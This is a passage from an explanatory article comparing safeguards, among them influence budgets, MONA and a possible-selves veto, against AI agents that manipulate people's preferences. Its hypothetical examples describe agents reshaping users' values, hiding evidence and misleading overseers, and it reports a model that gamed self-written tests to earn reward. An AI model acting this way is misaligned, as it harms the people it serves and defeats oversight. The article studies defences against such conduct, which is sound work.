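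Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific versions slowed this change in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some change. They conclude that removing the motive makes a system safe only if preferences are stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them rarely do harm. If the articles that most interest someone also happen to radicalise them, an agent will still radicalise them without any motive to do so. Experiments alone also can't measure the required effects over more than one step, so the method needs a simulator or further assumptions.

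The natural-shifts objective that Carroll and colleagues discuss follows the same idea. It scores each step by the preferences that the person would probably have had by then if the agent had done nothing:

U_NS = the sum, over t and θ, of P(θ(t) = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s(t), a(t), s(t+1))

This safeguard mostly frees Bob from lock-in. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI shows him one more theory because he wants it at that moment, then stops because he would have recovered by the next step without the AI. It doesn't help Derek, who would have gone on wanting to be a poet if left alone, so the AI still talks him into it. It doesn't help Diana either, whom nobody would have nudged. Carroll and colleagues also consider a version that maximises real-time reward but rules out any change to the natural course of preferences. In most of their examples, it permits only doing nothing.

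### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, and that designers should therefore limit it. They compare the agent's policy π with a baseline policy π₀. The baseline might be minimal intervention, but for a teaching system it might be a human tutor. The influence at step t is the distance between the person's expected preferences under the two policies:

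Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ(t)], E_π₀[θ(t)])

The agent may use only policies that satisfy both

the sum, over all steps t, of Δ(t) ≤ B

and

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step t

where B is the total influence budget and δ is the limit for any one step.

In the greasy kitchen example, suppose d is the number of notches by which the owner's standard has dropped below its natural level, and a budget limits the sum of d over the weeks of the year. Without a budget, the robot's best plan is to lower the standard by one notch a week for 31 weeks, which brings the sum to 1,116. With a budget of 100, the robot can lower it by one notch in week 1, which adds 51 to the sum because it counts in each of the 51 weeks that follow, and by another in week 3, which adds 49. It will do so, because the two notches earn it 3.1 and 2.9 points. The budget makes the influence much smaller, but the robot still has a motive to use the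 whole budget.

The formula also has gaps. Kanwal and Tran want δ to limit how fast preferences change, but the formula limits how far they have moved, so an agent could shift someone's preferences by the whole of δ in a single step. And because the formula compares averages, the measured influence might be zero for an agent that was equally likely to push a user towards either of two opposite extremes.

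Kanwal and Tran leave open how to represent preferences, how to measure the distance, which baseline to use and how large the limits should be. The budget is useless if the AI's model of the person is wrong. In the heroin AI's model, the human had the same compound preference all along, so a forced dose uses none of the budget. Hiding the plates also uses none, because it doesn't change the owner's preferences. Kanwal and Tran propose a separate rule that a system must not increase factual errors, but it covers only beliefs that help form preferences, and a belief about the plates may not be one.

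### Short horizons with someone else's foresight

A short horizon can keep the robot from lowering its owner's standard, but it also keeps it from doing anything useful that takes longer to pay off. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the safety of a short horizon without this cost. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent learns to maximise only

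the immediate reward + an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later

The overseer gives this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action.

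One experiment with MONA closely resembles naive wireheading, with software tests in place of wishes. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so trivial code could pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on better tests kept aside for evaluation. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code much better, because the model was not rewarded at the first step for making the second step easy.

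MONA doesn't prevent failures that earn the agent its reward within a single step. Hiding the plates earns the 9 at once, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't fix flattery. The agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about what its action will achieve. MONA stops naive wireheading only if the reward takes more than one step to arrive. In the one-day example, the robot edits the owner and collects its score the same evening, so a horizon of one day doesn't prevent it.

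MONA also limits an agent's abilities, because the agent has no reason to learn an excellent strategy if its overseer can't see the point of it. An example of such a strategy is the move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues proposed the method for future systems with strongly superhuman abilities. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

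### Giving every possible self a veto

All of these safeguards choose whose judgement counts, whether it is the present person, the person who would have existed without the agent, or an overseer. Carroll and colleagues also consider a rule that avoids the choice. It calls a policy unambiguously desirable if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

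EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π under the reward function of θ. Among the policies that pass, the agent must choose a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better under one reward function and at least as good under all the others.

The efficiency condition is essential in the kitchen example. Doing nothing and editing the owner both leave the kitchen dirty. Both are worth 0 by the original preference and 1 by the preference about light, so editing passes the test. But cleaning is worth 0.6 by the original preference and 1 by the preference about light, so it beats editing, and the efficiency condition rules editing out.

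Natural Bob rates being shown a conspiracy theory 110 lower than inaction, so any policy that shows him even one fails the test, and the AI can only do nothing. This may be right for Bob, but Diana's numbers are the same, so the test also stops the AI personal trainer from nudging her even once, although she would be glad of it afterwards.

The rule also becomes stricter as the agent becomes more able to change people. If the robot could make its owner love grease, the grease-loving owner would be one of the reachable selves and would object to cleaning, so the robot would not be allowed to clean. If drugs or brain surgery could give a person almost any values, as Armstrong supposed, almost every action would have some possible self who objected to it. The rule would then allow the robot to do very little in the same conditions that make naive wireheading possible.

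Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would probably recommend inaction in most real situations, which would make it trivial. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is very cautious, and suggest that if no action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. The rule still depends on a correct list of possible selves. The heroin AI would list only the human with U(++,−), and it calculates that this human prefers the dose.

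The table shows which safeguards stop which of the four failures. "Misreading" means the heroin AI's mistake of treating a preference it created as one the person always had.

| Safeguard | Naive wireheading | Misreading | Gradual shaping | Good rating, same preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring by present preferences | Removes the motive | No help | Removes the motive to make people easier to please; lock-in and side effects remain | No help |
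| Direct learning of a fixed reward function | Removes the motive if the model of behaviour is right | No help; the heroin AI already does this | Removes the motive if the model of behaviour is right | Helps only if the model allows for deceived users |
| Counterfactual preferences | Removes the motive | Helps only if all evidence comes from people the agent hasn't affected | Removes the motive; side effects remain | No help |
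| Constraint on actions | Forbids it, in a one-step setting | Helps only if initial beliefs come from people the agent hasn't affected | Forbids it, unless the rule allows small mismatches | Forbids it, in a one-step setting |
| Reward computed from the agent's beliefs | No help | No help | No help | Removes the motive if the reward function can read the beliefs |
| Path-specific and natural-shifts objectives | Remove the motive | No help | Remove the motive; side effects remain | No help |
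| Influence budget | Forbids it if the distance measure detects the change | No help | Limits the amount | No help |
| Short horizon with an overseer's approval | Helps only if the change takes more than one step to pay off | No help | Removes the motive if the gain comes later | No help |
| Veto for every possible self | Rules it out, but may leave only inaction | No help | Rules it out where honest work is better for every self; may leave only inaction | Helps only if the informed person counts as a possible self |
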